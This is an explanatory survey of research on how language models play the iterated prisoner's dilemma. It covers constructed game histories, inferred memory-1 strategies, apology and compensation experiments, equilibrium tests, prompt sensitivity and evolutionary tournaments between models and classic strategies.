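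A player that knows its opponent's strategy doesn't have to guess p. Tit for Tat always accepts the offer, which raises the player's expected total from 10 points to 27. Grim and Always Defect never accept it. Forgiver and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift both cooperate after DD without any offer, so a player facing either of them isn't trapped. It can get 3 points immediately by cooperating or 5 by defecting, the same choice it would have after CC.

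A model that keeps defecting in a "DD trapped" test may be pessimistic about the other player, or may expect the game to end soon. The length of the constructed history affects how reasonable the pessimism is. One round of DD could easily be a bad start between two players willing to cooperate, but twenty rounds in which the other player kept defecting after several attempts to cooperate are much better evidence that it is playing Always Defect or Grim.

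### Making peace after CD and DC

In the two one-sided states, cooperation repairs the relationship and defection prolongs the conflict against Tit for Tat, but not against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The table shows the expected totals at δ = 0.9 for a player who makes one move and then restores mutual cooperation as quickly as possible.

| State | Opponent | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|---|
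| CD | Tit for Tat | 30 | 29.3 |
| CD | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 25.2 | 28 |
| DC | Tit for Tat | 27 | 25.3 |
| DC | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 25.2 | 28 |

Against Tit for Tat, cooperating is the fastest way back to mutual cooperation. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift defects in the round after either state, and it returns to cooperation only if the player defects in that round too. Against that strategy, a defection that looks like retaliation or continued exploitation can be the fastest way to restore mutual cooperation.

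One round of history also leaves out who started the conflict. A player in CD may be the victim of an unprovoked defection, or it may have exploited the other player a round earlier and now be accepting punishment from Tit for Tat. Forgiveness means something different in the two cases. When Pal and colleagues showed models two rounds instead of one, GPT-5 would cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player the round before.

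A player who cooperates after defecting may be making a mistake rather than trying to make amends. In the robot experiment, 52% of subjects cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, and 24% did so in at least three games. They knew that once they had defected, the robot would defect for the rest of the game, so cooperating only lost them points. Duffy and colleagues treat these moves as errors, and subjects with lower reflection scores made more of them.

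### Which strategies each state can separate

Each state divides the six deterministic strategies into those that cooperate next and those that defect:

| Last round | Cooperate next | Defect next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Forgiver | Always Defect |
| CD | Always Cooperate | Always Defect, Tit for Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Forgiver |
| DC | Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat, Forgiver | Always Defect, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift |
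| DD | Always Cooperate, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Forgiver | Always Defect, Tit for Tat, Grim |

CC separates only Always Defect from the rest, so a model that passes the temptation test could still be playing any of the other five strategies. DC and DD are more informative. Of these two situations, Tit for Tat cooperates only after DC and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift only after DD, so testing both identifies each strategy. Two pairs remain unresolved until CD separates Always Cooperate from Forgiver and CC separates Always Defect from Grim.

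The four states together distinguish all six strategies, and all four are needed. Without DC, for example, Tit for Tat and Grim give identical answers. The six strategies cover only part of what a model might do, because two possible moves in each of four states allow sixteen fixed patterns, and a model may also vary its answer within a state.

### Two meanings of "temptation"

In "CC temptation", the player has just received 3 points for mutual cooperation and could try for 5 by defecting. But the 5-point payoff is itself called temptation, so some researchers use T for the state DC, in which the player has just received it. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) names all four states by the payoff just received: R for CC, S for CD, T for DC and P for DD. A player who cooperates after CC is continuing mutual cooperation, while one who cooperates after DC has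 just defected against a cooperator. A table that reports "cooperation under temptation" is therefore ambiguous unless it also gives both players' previous moves.

An older set of names describes the cooperative response instead of the situation. Santa-Barbara's doctoral thesis on pairs of human players, *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (1971), calls cooperation after CC "trustworthiness", after CD "forgiveness", after DC "repentance" and after DD "trust". These names avoid the clash over T, but they attribute a motive to the player. For example, the people who cooperated with an unforgiving robot after defecting would count as repentant. Santa-Barbara also found that pairs who reached a high level of cooperation combined cooperative signals with firm retaliation, so a high forgiveness score alone would not have identified them.

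### Apologies and compensation after each outcome

Ufeoshi and colleagues used constructed outcomes to study whether models apologise and what they do next. Between August and October 2026, they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, two copies of one model received the same outcome, each from its own side. Each copy decided whether to apologise, could write a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list. Each then saw what the other had written and chose its next move, and the trial ended.

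The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the conventional version, each player received 2 points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the other player received 10. The mild version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8. The harsh version made the same change and raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

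Running each combination of model, outcome and payoffs ten times gave 480 trials. In another 7,680 trials, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In a final 480, an apologising agent could offer compensation by taking on some of the other agent's penalty points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. In the trials with an earlier round, they were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely, respectively, to apologise after exploiting the other player than after being exploited. For Claude the difference was 14 points. Mistral was instead 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited.

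The relationship between apologising and cooperating on the next move depended on the state. After exploiting the other copy, Claude cooperated in 73% of the trials in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it didn't. After being exploited, it cooperated in 48% of the trials with an apology and 68% of those without. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of the trials with an apology and 94% of those without. Pooling the four states would mix these opposite patterns.

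Each one-sided trial also shows how the same model acts as exploiter and as exploited. After exploiting its copy and apologising, Gemini cooperated 99% of the time, while the exploited copy cooperated 46% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 66%. The same model can therefore look eager to make amends or slow to forgive, depending on its role.

The table shows what happened after DC when compensation was available. The last two columns cover only the trials in which the exploiter paid something.

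| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment (points) | Exploiter cooperated next | Exploited copy cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, but the exploited copy cooperated in return in all 8 trials with a payment and in only 4 of the 22 without one. The payments may have persuaded the other copy, but Gemini chose when to pay, so those trials may also have differed in other ways, such as in what the messages promised. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation after 3 of 14 apologies with a payment and 9 of 16 without. Ufeoshi and colleagues present all of these figures as associations. Assigning payments at random could test whether they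 cause cooperation.

After mutual defection, only Mistral paid anything. It paid in all 30 trials, and in 21 of them both copies then defected again.

Some of the defections may have happened because the models confused the options. Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation, but in one message after mutual cooperation, Claude proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA". In the trials with compensation, Claude apologised 13 times after it had cooperated, and each time both copies then defected. After being exploited, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials, encouraged both sides to play Option A, and then played it. A defection caused by such confusion isn't evidence of greed or retaliation. A test with neutral option names should therefore check that the model can say which option leaves both players better off if both choose it.

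The harsh version also makes it hard to interpret a defection by a player who has just been exploited. Two players who take turns exploiting each other lose 0 and 10 in alternate rounds, an average of 5, which is the same as they lose by cooperating. The usual condition 2R > T + S doesn't hold, so the defection could be the player taking its turn. In at least one message, Claude described a defection this way, as a move "to balance things out".

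### Constructed histories and played ones

In many experiments, a model's only information about earlier rounds is the text in its prompt. An invented history can therefore produce the same prompt as a game in which those moves were actually played, and the model is then equally likely to cooperate. The prompts differ when the one from the played game also includes the model's earlier reasoning or messages, because an invented history lacks these unless the experimenter writes them too.

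More often, the difference is in which histories occur. Pal and colleagues had their five models play ten-round games in all fifteen pairings, telling them that the game would last at least ten rounds. Every player cooperated in every round, so the games produced 150 rounds of CC and no information about the other three states. The constructed histories gave 50 answers per model in each of those three.

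Playing against fixed programs creates more variety, though the choice of program limits which states can occur. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) had a Mistral model play ten-round games against Always Defect, Always Cooperate and a random player, and measured its rates of troublemaking, exploitability, forgiveness and retaliation. Games against Always Defect can reach only CD and DD, and games against Always Cooperate only CC and DC. The random player can produce all four states, but a model that cooperates 90% of the time against an opponent that cooperates half the time will reach DC in just 5% of rounds, or once every two games on average.

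*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents with different probabilities of cooperating. None of the three models was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same time in any condition. Random opponents are an odd test of those traits because they ignore what the model does, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness can change their behaviour. A player that cares only about its points should defect against them in every state.

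Reactive opponents respond to the model, so its own choices determine which states it sees. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 fixed strategies as controlled opponents, on the grounds that their behaviour is the same for every model. A reactive strategy applies the same rule to every model, but its moves depend on what the model does. Tit for Tat never defects against a model that always cooperates, but it does defect against one that defects once, so the two models face different histories.

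In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a reasoning model from DeepSeek played 30 rounds against Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat or Grim. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds but not the opponent's strategy. All three opponents cooperate until the model defects, so if it never defects, all 30 rounds are CC and the three opponents can't be distinguished by their moves.

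Noise can move cooperative players out of CC. If two players always intend to cooperate and each move flips 10% of the time, CC occurs in 81% of rounds, CD and DC in 9% each, and DD in 1%. Tirapongprasert and colleagues warned the agents in the prompt that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. With that warning, CD no longer implies that the other player meant to exploit anyone, so forgiving it is more reasonable. Without such a warning, a constructed history tests how an agent responds to what looks like a deliberate defection.

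States that never occur between copies of a model can still matter when it meets other partners. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that copies of the larger Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of 50-round games when asked for a move without reasoning. On constructed histories of unbroken mutual defection, the same model still gave cooperation a probability of 82%, which suggests that it would readily try to restore cooperation. Yet its cooperation collapsed when it played against the smaller Llama-3-8B, which mostly defected. The constructed prompts also differed in format from those in the games, so the difference in behavior may not be due to the history being invented. Experimenters can test predictions based on constructed histories by having the model play a defecting partner and comparing its moves in the same states.

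## Inferring a model's strategy from its answers

A model's answers for the opening round and the four states make up a complete memory-1 strategy. An experimenter can use them to calculate how that strategy would do against any opponent, including ones the model has never played. Pal and colleagues did this with about 40,000 queries to five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, so the results apply only to the versions tested.

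### From counts to probabilities

The table shows how many times out of 50 each model chose the cooperative option, with the standard payoffs and the neutral option names L and R.

| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
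| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit for Tat |

Dividing each count by 50 gives the five probabilities. GPT-5, for example, cooperates with probability 1 in the first round, and with probabilities 1, 0, 0.54 and 1 after CC, CD, DC and DD. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after being exploited. The models differed mainly in what they did after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection.

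The strategy labels are less precise than the cooperation rates. After mutual defection (DD), Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always cooperates and Grim never does, while Gemini cooperated 42% of the time. Pal and colleagues labelled Gemini's answers in this experiment Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, but in another experiment they labelled a nearly identical set of answers, also with 42% cooperation after DD, as Grim.

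The probabilities also have wide margins of error. For GPT-5's 27 out of 50, the 95% interval is 40% to 67%. Four of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most likely answer almost every time, while GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort instead. Fifty identical answers from one of those four may therefore reflect only a slight preference, and the same model could give more mixed answers at the higher temperatures common in everyday use.

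As a control, Pal and colleagues told the models that there would be a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50. Their cooperation in the repeated game therefore depended on the prospect of later rounds. Llama cooperated all 50 times, so its opening move in the repeated game is not evidence that it took later rounds into account.

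### Calculating play against any opponent

When both players use memory-1 strategies, the last round determines the probability of each outcome in the next. Suppose two copies of GPT-5 have just played a round in which one defected and the other cooperated. The one that defected now cooperates with probability 0.54, and the other always defects. So their roles reverse with probability 0.54, and both defect with probability 0.46. If both defect, both cooperate in the round after that.

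To get the average payoff, let v be the list of probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, and let M be the 4 × 4 table of probabilities of moving from each outcome to each other one. After t − 1 further rounds the probabilities are vM^(t−1). If g lists the player's payoffs from the four outcomes and the game stops after each round with probability w, the average payoff per round is

π = w · v · [I − (1 − w)M]⁻¹ · g,

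where I is the identity matrix. The formula adds up the payoffs from all rounds, weights each by the chance that the game gets that far, and divides by the expected number of rounds, 1/w.

### Testing for an equilibrium

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of itself does. For a memory-1 strategy, it is enough to check opponents that use deterministic memory-1 rules. A memory-1 player's next move depends only on the last round, so an opponent gains nothing from a longer memory or from randomising. With two possible moves in each of five situations, there are 2⁵ = 32 such opponents. A partner strategy must pass this test and cooperate fully with a copy of itself.

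All five models' strategies passed both tests in an endless game. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, and so lasted 100 rounds on average, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies passed both.

Claude's Forgiver shows how small the difference can be. As the previous section explained, a constant defector gets 5 and 1 points in turn against Forgiver, so it averages the same 3 points a round as a cooperator but gets the 5 first. In an endless game the order makes no difference, but it does if the game can stop. With continuation probability δ = 1 − w, the expected totals are

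always defecting: (5 + δ) / (1 − δ²)

always cooperating: 3 / (1 − δ)

difference: 2 / (1 + δ).

The difference is positive at every δ, so Forgiver fails the test whenever there is any chance of stopping. At w = 0.01, however, the defector's expected score is 301 points instead of 300. Like Forgiver, GPT-5 fails because it never cooperates after CD and always cooperates after DD. Gemini fails because it sometimes opens with a defection and recovers slowly. Against Gemini's strategy, a copy of that strategy averages 2.96 points a round, while Claude's strategy averages 2.98.

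Pal and colleagues also drew a million random memory-1 opponents to measure how badly a strategy fails. At w = 0.01, 2% of them earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself. The figures were 0.8% for GPT-5 and less than 0.01% for Gemini.

Llama's pass is uncertain. An opponent can defect once and then cooperate until Llama cooperates. The opponent gains 2 points from the defection and loses 3 in each round that Llama retaliates, so it comes out ahead if Llama forgives more than about 34% of defections. Llama forgave 26%, but the 95% interval, 16% to 40%, includes that threshold. A few more forgiving answers out of 50 would have made Llama fail.

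Passing is also not the same as playing well, since Always Defect passes too.

### Shorter games

The probability of another round is the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026). To test whether models respond to it, Pal and colleagues added a sentence saying that the game would end after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Theory predicts less cooperation as the probability of ending rises, especially after a defection.

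The table lists cooperative answers out of 50 in the order first round, CC, CD, DC, DD. It leaves out Claude, whose answers at all four probabilities matched those in the original experiment. Where it gives a range, the paper's supplement contains two different counts for the same experiment.

| Model | Not mentioned | w = 0.01 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 41, 50, 0, 1, 21 | 49, 50, 0, 0–3, 21–24 | 10–23, 44, 0, 0, 3–6 |
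| GPT-4o | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 17–41 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 13–28 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 50, 0, 27, 50 | 50, 50, 0, 43, 50 | 49, 50, 0, 9, 32 |
| Llama | 50, 50, 13, 49, 28 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 |

Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the predicted direction. GPT-5 changed little up to w = 0.2 and then became much less likely to make amends at w = 0.5. Claude kept playing Forgiver, although at w = 0.5 every one of the million random opponents earned more against Forgiver than Forgiver earns against itself. GPT-4o's cooperation after DD rose and fell without a clear pattern in both sets of counts.

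Llama switched to Grim as soon as the prompt mentioned stopping, even at a 1% chance, and kept using it. A chance that small barely changes the incentives, so Llama was probably reacting more to the mention of stopping than to its probability. Pal and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 reacted more extremely, defecting in every round once it was told of even a very small stopping probability.

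Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted sensibly to the stopping probability but failed the equilibrium test at all four values. Llama passed at all four without adjusting, because it played Grim, which is an equilibrium up to w = 0.5 with these payoffs. A test at a single stopping probability would not have shown which models adjusted.

### Costlier cooperation

In another experiment, mutual cooperation paid 10 points, cooperating alone 0, defecting alone 10 + x, and mutual defection x. A player therefore gains x by defecting, whatever the other does. Pal and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 for x. When x is 0, a player's own move doesn't affect its payoff, and when x is 10, mutual defection pays as much as mutual cooperation, so only the values from 1 to 9 give a prisoner's dilemma.

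GPT-5 again responded much as theory predicts. Between x = 1 and x = 9, its cooperation fell from 32 to 11 out of 50 after DC and from 49 to 24 after DD. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 46 to 5. GPT-4o moved from Win-Stay, Lose-Shift to Grim once x reached 2. Llama became less cooperative after DD, but its forgiveness after CD rose from 13 at x = 2 to 30 at x = 3 and had fallen to 5 at x = 5.

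Claude played Forgiver at every value up to 9. The calculation above shows where that stops being safe. For any payoffs, Forgiver resists a constant defector only if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P) = x / (10 − x).

In an endless game this holds up to x = 5, where the two sides are equal, but at δ = 0.99 it holds only up to x = 4. Claude's strategy stopped passing the equilibrium test at exactly these points. Cooperation was still possible at higher x, since Grim needs only δ ≥ x/10. Claude could have protected itself by becoming less forgiving after mutual defection, as GPT-5 did.

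### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also repeated their ten-round games between models with a prompt that gave the exact number of rounds. In every game, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated to the end. None of the five applied the reasoning for defecting in the last round to earlier rounds.

Claude and GPT-4o always defected when told that they were playing a single round, and Gemini usually did. They could therefore find the best move in an isolated round, but they did not defect in the last round of a ten-round game, where the incentives are the same. The prompt gave the length of the game and the number of the current round but did not say outright that this round was the last, so the models may not have inferred it. A later section compares final-round play across more models.

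### Nine added sentences

Next, Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the original prompt and inferred each strategy again. The table gives the closest match, which is often approximate.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Grim |
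| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Grim |
| "Think about winning" | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Grim | Grim |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Grim | Grim | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Grim |
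| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Always Cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Forgiver |

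The third sentence adds little to the original prompt, which already says that the final reward is the total number of points. Yet adding it changed Claude's strategy from Forgiver to Always Defect, and it had nearly the same effect on Gemini and GPT-4o.

The added sentence, which told the models to maximise points, also lowered their scores. In a calculated tournament among the five resulting strategies, with w = 0.01, the three defectors averaged about 1.36 points a round, GPT-5 averaged 1.54, and Llama, playing Grim, averaged 1.79. Without the added sentence, every model had averaged more than 2.9. These models apparently took the instruction as one to defect, which is the best choice in a single round but scores poorly over a hundred rounds.

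The cooperative sentences that produced Always Cooperate also had a drawback, because they left the model open to exploitation by any opponent. "Be a saint" had this effect on every model except Llama, which still retaliated in all 50 trials.

### The tournaments between inferred strategies

For each of 15 experiments without a competitive or cooperative sentence, Pal and colleagues calculated the results of a round-robin tournament among the five inferred strategies, in which each strategy also played a copy of itself. In the text of the paper, they report that Claude won 12 tournaments and placed in the top three every time, and they conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models. The detailed results in the supplement don't support this. There, Claude came first, alone or tied, in seven of the 15 tournaments, and last in two, one with w = 0.5 and the other with x = 9.

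Most of the rankings also depend on very small differences in score. In the original experiment, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 to 14.9792. Each score is the sum of five averages, and unbroken cooperation would give 15. Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always cooperate with each other, so their scores can differ only through how they handle Gemini's occasional opening defection. Gemini's suspicious play raised its score when cooperating meant giving up many points. At x = 9, it averaged 13.6 points a round against Claude, which averaged 5.0.

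### Is one round of memory enough?

All these calculations assume that a model responds only to the previous round. The best test of this assumption is Pal and colleagues' own experiment that showed the models two rounds instead of one. Each state in the last round can follow any of four possible earlier rounds. If the assumption holds, the model's choice should not depend on which of the four it was.

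In the table, the number before the arrow is the count of cooperative answers out of 50 with one round shown. The range after the arrow covers the counts for the four two-round histories, also out of 50.

| Last round | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 50 → 0–50 | 50 → 47–50 | 50 → 43–50 | 50 → 46–50 | 50 → 50 |
| CD | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0–2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0–46 | 13 → 0–50 |
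| DC | 50 → 0–50 | 1 → 0–3 | 0 → 0 | 27 → 1–32 | 49 → 9–50 |
| DD | 50 → 0–50 | 21 → 0–29 | 0 → 0–4 | 50 → 16–48 | 28 → 50 |

Only GPT-4o comes close to passing. Claude's behavior changes the most. With one round shown, it always cooperated after exploiting the other player. With two rounds shown, it did so only if the other player had exploited it in the round before that, which would make the players even. After the other three histories, it defected all 50 times.

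Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection (DD), which looks almost random. When it was shown two rounds, it cooperated 29 times if the players had been cooperating before the mutual defection, and never otherwise. Some of the apparent randomness may therefore have arisen because Gemini wasn't shown the earlier moves.

The extra round can reverse a prediction. Suppose Claude opens with cooperation and Gemini with defection. According to the one-round answers, both will probably defect in the second round. Claude will then cooperate every other round until Gemini cooperates too, usually within a few attempts. The two-round answers also predict mutual defection in the second round, but Claude then defects again in the third. Claude cooperates in the fourth, but Gemini defects because it never cooperated after two rounds of mutual defection. This pattern repeats every three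 rounds, and Claude averages 0.67 points to Gemini's 2.33. Claude averaged 2.98 against Gemini in the calculated tournament because the one-round answers predict a quick return to cooperation.

Two rounds may not be enough either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play each other in games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. With one round shown, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, the rate fell as the history grew:

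| Past rounds shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 99% | 92% | 85% | 36% | 23% | 12% | 21% |

Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 85%. The other five models, including Llama 3.3 70B, stayed at or very near 100% with anything from one to 80 rounds. This agreement supports the one-round method less than it seems to, because games with almost unbroken cooperation hardly ever reach CD, DC or DD, where the two-round answers differed most.

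The content of the older rounds probably matters more than the length of the prompt. In a related game about trust, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

Models also seem to retain more than the last round internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained small classifiers to read an opponent's past moves from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B in the fifteenth round of a game. The opponent's first and last moves were the easiest to recover. A model can carry information without using it, but a one-round prompt leaves out the opening move.

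### Isolated answers and running games

Pal and colleagues' own games do little to show whether a model's isolated answers match its real play. The models always cooperated in the games with no fixed end, so those games never tested their answers after CD, DC and DD. Only Gemini's first move was uncertain, and its 82% chance of opening with cooperation implies about a 30% chance of doing so in all six of its openings.

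Researchers can also infer a strategy from recorded games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers on games played by four known strategies and used them to label models' play in ten-round games. GPT-4o's play looked most like Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (34%) and Always Cooperate (26%). This conflicts only partly with Pal and colleagues, who inferred Grim, because Grim was not one of the four labels and a game of unbroken cooperation looks the same under Grim as under three of the four.

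Economists use a related technique, strategy frequency estimation, which finds the mix of listed strategies that best explains a set of recorded moves. It also works only if the true strategy is on the list and the games reach the states where the listed strategies differ. Constructed histories remove both requirements but leave out most of the game.

Inferring a strategy from a model's answers about single rounds is least reliable when the model learns about its opponent as it plays. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in its tournaments explained their moves by patterns they had noticed in the opponent's play, and adapted to them. A model that has just recognised that its opponent is playing Always Defect may stop cooperating after mutual defection (DD), even if it chose to cooperate when shown only one round of DD.

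The answer format may also affect a model's choices. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter without explanation, while many deployed agents write out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, when shown 80 past rounds, cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it. That result comes from the game where reasoning made the most difference to the model.

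The layout of the history seems to matter less. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) presented the same past rounds to GPT-5.2 in different formats, and its cooperation rate mostly changed by less than 10 percentage points. An experimenter predicting play in a running game should therefore worry more about how many past rounds the prompt includes than about how it presents them. The most direct check would be to infer a strategy from isolated answers, use it to predict the model's moves against an opponent that sometimes defects, and then play that game with its full history in the prompt.

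## Tournaments between models and classic strategies

In a tournament, a model plays whole games against many different opponents and can respond to each one as the game unfolds. In an evolutionary tournament, players that score well get more copies in the next phase, so a model's success also depends on how the mix of opponents changes.

### How an evolutionary tournament runs

In each phase, every player plays every other. For the next phase, the organiser includes more copies of the types that scored well and fewer of those that scored badly, keeping the total number of players the same. This kind of tournament replaces the whole population at once by a fixed rule, whereas the Moran process replaces one player at a time and partly at random.

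Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven such tournaments, once each, with five phases. Six of them started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Let F be a type's average points per move, and F̄ the average of F across all types still present. A type with N copies is then due

N × (F / F̄)²

copies in the next phase, rounded to the nearest whole number. Squaring the ratio makes selection stronger. When the rounded numbers add up to too many players, the rule removes the surplus one copy at a time, always from the lowest scorer still present. When they add up to too few, it duplicates the highest scorer.

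Rounding has a large effect in such a small population. A type with two copies is due two again if it scores anywhere from 13% below the average to 12% above it, while a type with six copies is due a seventh if it scores just over 4% above the average. A common type can therefore gain a copy with a smaller lead than a rare type needs.

### Seven tournaments, 31,949 decisions

Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google. Four used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The classic strategies included Tit for Tat, Generous Tit for Tat, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and Grim. Suspicious Tit for Tat opens with a defection, Prober defects in the second round to test its opponent, and Gradual punishes for longer after each new defection. Alternator and Random ignore the opponent's moves. The Bayesian player estimates which of four simple strategies it faces and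 plays the best reply.

Each model received a prompt with the standard payoffs, the stopping probability and up to 20 past moves of the match. It was instructed to maximise its total score and to give its reasoning before its move. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, for an average of about ten, four or 1.3 rounds, and no match went past 30. One run put a random player back into the population at every phase. The seventh run, a "showdown", started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and Random.

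| Tournament | Gemini cooperated | Gemini copies at end | OpenAI cooperated | OpenAI copies at end | Most numerous at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 2 | 80.9% | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 2 | 80.2% | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 | All twelve types tied (2) |
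| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer models, 10%, random players added | 84.4% | 3 | 87.3% | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4) |
| Showdown, 10% | 92.5% | 6 | 95.7% | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6) |

The two models differed most in the run where each round had a 75% chance of being the last. A 25% chance of another round is too low to sustain cooperation, even against Grim. Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in the longer games and had disappeared from the population by the third phase. Only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat survived, and both open with a defection. With everyone defecting, each player earned about 1 point a move in the final phase, a third of what they would have earned by all cooperating.

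Over that whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. The figures are close because GPT-4o mini played only while there were still many cooperators to earn points from, whereas Gemini also played the final phases, when points were harder to earn. Gemini ranked only fourth by average score in the tournament it dominated, so at least two extinct types had higher averages.

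At a 25% stopping probability, the population with the newer models never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot" between naive cooperation and exploitation. But Random, a weak player, also kept both its copies through all five phases, so the scores were probably too close together to change the number of copies after rounding.

The copying rule also makes the result of the showdown harder to interpret. Claude cooperated 95.8% of the time and finished with five copies, ahead of GPT-4o mini, which fell from five copies to three between the third and fourth phases. To fall that far on its score alone, GPT-4o mini would have had to score at least 16% below the average. It more probably lost copies in the final adjustment, which removes surplus copies from the lowest scorer, however narrow the gap.

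Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models are highly competitive. In the six tournaments with twelve types, they ranked between fourth and ninth by average score and died out only once. These results are respectable, but surviving is not very hard, because a type can score 13% below average and still qualify to keep both its copies.

### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated each model's "strategic fingerprint", which is how often it cooperated after each of the four states. The table gives the percentages for the newer models. A dash means the model never made a move after that state.

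| Model and tournament | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Gemini, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Gemini, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
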